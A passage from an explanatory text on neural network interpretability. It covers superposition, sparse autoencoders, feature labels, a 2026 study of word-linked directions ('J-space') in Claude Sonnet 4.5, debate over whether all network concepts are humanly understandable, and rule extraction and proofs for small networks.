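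Kolen's warning still applies to networks whose states drift apart or never settle into a fixed number of groups. Wiles, Blair and Bodén write in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can store an automaton's states as separate regions, but can also learn languages that no finite automaton can process. The bracket network that produced ever larger automata may have learned such a language. Kolen thought this doesn't matter to an engineer who wants only the automaton and will throw the network away, because the automaton then doesn't have to describe the network.

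### Three features in two numbers

So far we have assumed that we can say what the inputs and hidden states represent. In a language model, we first have to find the features, and there may be more of them than units. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores features as overlapping directions, and few of them are active at a time.

Two activations can store three features. We give the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the three corners of a triangle. To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the results. If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first two are active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. In both cases, only the active features have positive readings.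 But if all three are active, the activations are (0, 0), the same as when none are, so the scheme works only if the three features rarely occur together. With thousands of activations instead of two, there is room for a very large number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover such directions, but these networks don't reproduce the original activations exactly. The part they miss may contain information about features. In the example with three features, an autoencoder given (0, 0) can't detect that all three are active. Some autoencoders also keep only the strongest features at each point in a text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this design assumes a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. If the assumption is wrong for some feature, the autoencoder leaves that feature out, and people who examine the remaining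 features won't know it is missing.

A feature also needs a label, and a label can fit a feature's strongest activations while describing the rest badly. Suppose a feature labeled "dogs" responds most strongly to words about dogs. In a new text with 2,000 words about dogs, the feature is active on 1,000 words, 600 of which are about dogs. The label then fits 60% of the words that activate the feature, but only 30% of the words about dogs activate it. To find this out, researchers have to use the label to predict activity on text they didn't use to choose the label. Even a label that predicts when a feature is active may not show how the feature affects the output.

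### What a language model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took the opposite approach and started from words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a search, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a direction in the activations that corresponds to each token in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the chance that the model will produce a given token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to find directions that make the model likely to use a word in general, not just in one sentence.

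The Jacobian lens is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how small changes in each input affect each output. Applied to the model's activations, the lens gives a ranked list of words. The J-space is the part of the activations that can be expressed with a few of the directions that correspond to words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through processing. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" while the model was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match.

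These labels fit past activity and also predict what happens when researchers change the activations. To test this, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and replaced that item's direction with another item's before the model answered. The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They also compared this with a more ordinary way to find a concept, recording the activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name. About 6% or 7% of the variance in such a concept's activations lay in the J-space. Swapping that part put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5%. So when the model names a concept, its answer depends mostly on a small part of what it stores about that concept.

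A typical position in the text has about 25 active word directions, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Most features found by sparse autoencoders lie outside the J-space. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. When the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, recognised sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that need several steps fell almost to zero.

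The same information can exist both inside and outside the J-space. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, although someone who read only the words in the lens would have predicted French.

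Much of the 90% of the model outside the J-space can probably still be described, since most of the features there seem to concern syntax and bookkeeping, and linguists have names for many of these. In one test, the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens when the model correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, but it did appear when the model was asked what part of speech would come next. The J-space contains only what the model is ready to put into words, and a researcher who studied the model could describe more. The basic lens also misses any concept that takes a phrase to express, because it produces only single tokens, though the researchers have tried extensions that cover some phrases.

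### Could every concept be within human reach?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters for a network's behaviour, a view called explanatory optimism. The hope behind it is that if researchers can name most features, perhaps they can name all of them. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a network's computation but can't be made understandable to people by any amount of effort or translation. A merely unfamiliar concept isn't alien, because people can learn it.

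Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the conjecture to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise understand any other of the same kind, if it has notebooks and other aids.

A person with a pencil and enough time could simulate any network by doing its arithmetic, but they wouldn't learn how the trained XOR network solves the problem by doing this. To be optimistic about explaining networks with symbols, we would need a reason to think that there is also a shorter account in terms people can grasp.

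Work on modular multiplication gives the conjecture some support. The representation looked like an uninterpretable mixture of frequencies until a researcher put the numbers in a different order and saw a clock. A representation that looks strange can therefore use a concept that mathematicians already have. The work on the J-space also supports the weak form of the conjecture for one important kind of task, since the model depends on directions with recognisable names when it answers questions in several steps.

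A method that starts from the vocabulary can find only concepts that have names in it. If the model had a concept with no name there, the Jacobian lens would either miss it or report the nearest ordinary words. The lens's success therefore shows that familiar concepts matter, but it provides very little evidence about whether unfamiliar ones do too.

We would also have to decide what "most" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained as a possible measure. By that measure, the J-space is a minor part of the model, yet removing its main contents destroys the model's ability to reason in several steps. A measure based on how much removing a part changes the output would rank the J-space much higher for that task and lower for others. Even if every feature had a clear name, a complete account could be too long to follow, as Suzuki and Wang's theorem implies for a network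 that has memorised a great many facts.

### Partial accounts that we can check

An incomplete rule is more useful if we state how often it fails. If a rule agrees with a network on all 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on no more than 0.1% of inputs of that kind. We also need to state which inputs the error rate applies to, because it can be higher on others. The dark matter formula from the previous section matched its network fairly well on familiar data but much less well on denser clumps.

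We can sometimes do better by restricting the rule to a range of inputs where it has no exceptions. Thrun's validity interval analysis extracts if-then rules by passing ranges of values through a network instead of single values. Suppose that in the hand-made XOR network, x1 is between 0.8 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 0.2. Their sum is then between 0.8 and 1.2, which is above h1's threshold of 0.5 and below h2's threshold of 1.5. So h1 is on, h2 is off, and the output is 1. This proves the rule "if x1 is at least 0.8 and x2 is at most 0.2, the output is 1" for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

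If we widen the ranges too far, the method can't produce a result. With x1 between 0.4 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.6, the sum could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6, and we can't tell whether either hidden unit is on. The ranges also tend to widen from layer to layer, so in a deep network we may have to start with very narrow ones. A rule that covers only tiny variations of one photograph may be true but explain little about how the network classifies photographs.

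Knowing the mechanism can make a proof much shorter. Checking by brute force that the odd-or-even network is right for every pattern of 20 inputs takes 1,048,576 runs. But every hidden unit depends only on how many inputs are on, so it is enough to check 21 cases, one for each count from 0 to 20. The proof also tests the explanation, because the shortcut wouldn't be valid if we had misunderstood the hidden units.

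Trained weights are rarely this tidy. Suppose training had left each weight from an input between 0.98 and 1.02, with everything else exact. With 20 inputs, the errors can add up to at most 0.4. This is less than the 0.5 between each hidden unit's threshold and the nearest whole number, so the proof still works. With 100 inputs, the errors could add up to 2 and the proof fails, although in practice most of them would cancel out and the network would nearly always be right. To prove that it is always right, we would have to examine the errors, which our explanation left out.
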